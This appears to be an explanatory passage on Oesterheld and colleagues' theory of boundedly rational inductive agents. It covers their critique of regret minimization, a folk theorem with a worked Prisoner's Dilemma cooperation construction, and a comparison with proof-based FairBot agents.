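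Another theorem covers options that look random to the agent. Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known payoff and a payoff equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the known payoff is below 0.5 and the known payoff when it is above 0.5. An ideal Bayesian would calculate the digit, which soon becomes impossible in practice.

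The agents must keep testing bad hypotheses, though less and less often, so they still risk making irreversible mistakes. The theory also accounts only for the reward in the current round. An agent that meets both conditions may ignore how its choice affects later decisions.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't require the agent to randomize, because they think a theory of choice should also work where independent randomness isn't available. They also object to the standard goal of minimizing regret, which is how much more reward another option would have given. In one of their examples, p is the probability that the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25, while one that always chooses option 1 has a regret of 0.25 but gets 0.75.

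### The folk theorem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for two such agents that play the same game repeatedly. If each player in a pattern of play, which may coordinate the players' actions, gets more on average than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, then there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to that one. Conversely, if the agents consider at least the simplest hypotheses, each gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

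In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation pays 2, so the agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time. The proof's construction works as follows, with example numbers:

1. In 96% of rounds, both players cooperate and receive 2. Each always estimates its payoff at 1.9.
2. In 1% of rounds, player 1 tests every hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than 1.9. Player 2 defects in these rounds, so player 1 receives 1.
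3. In another 1%, player 1 tests hypotheses that recommend cooperating and promise more than 1.9. Player 2 defects again, so player 1 receives 0.
4. In the remaining 2%, player 2 runs the same tests while player 1 defects.

The cooperative rounds, 96% of the total, contribute 1.92 to each player's average reward on their own, so neither player overestimates its reward. Every hypothesis that promises more than 1.9 earns less than it promised whenever its player tests it, so the player is justified in rejecting it. A hypothesis that recommends defecting would earn 3 in a normal round, but its player never tests it in one. Ordinary regret-minimizing learners, by contrast, end up defecting.

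This construction requires the two agents to coordinate their tests and punishments. The theorem shows that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show that two independently designed agents will cooperate. Other pairs can converge to something close to mutual defection. The theorem also allows play arbitrarily close to a lopsided pattern if both players average above 1. For example, if both players cooperate in 60% of rounds and only player 2 cooperates in the other 40%, player 1 averages 2.4 and player 2 averages 1.2.

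For large k, FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, and if S is sound, defectors can't exploit it even in a single game. But it needs its opponent's source code, and it cooperates only if it finds a proof within its search limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent needs neither the source code nor a proof, but it is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1 only in the long run, so an opponent can exploit it for any finite number of rounds.
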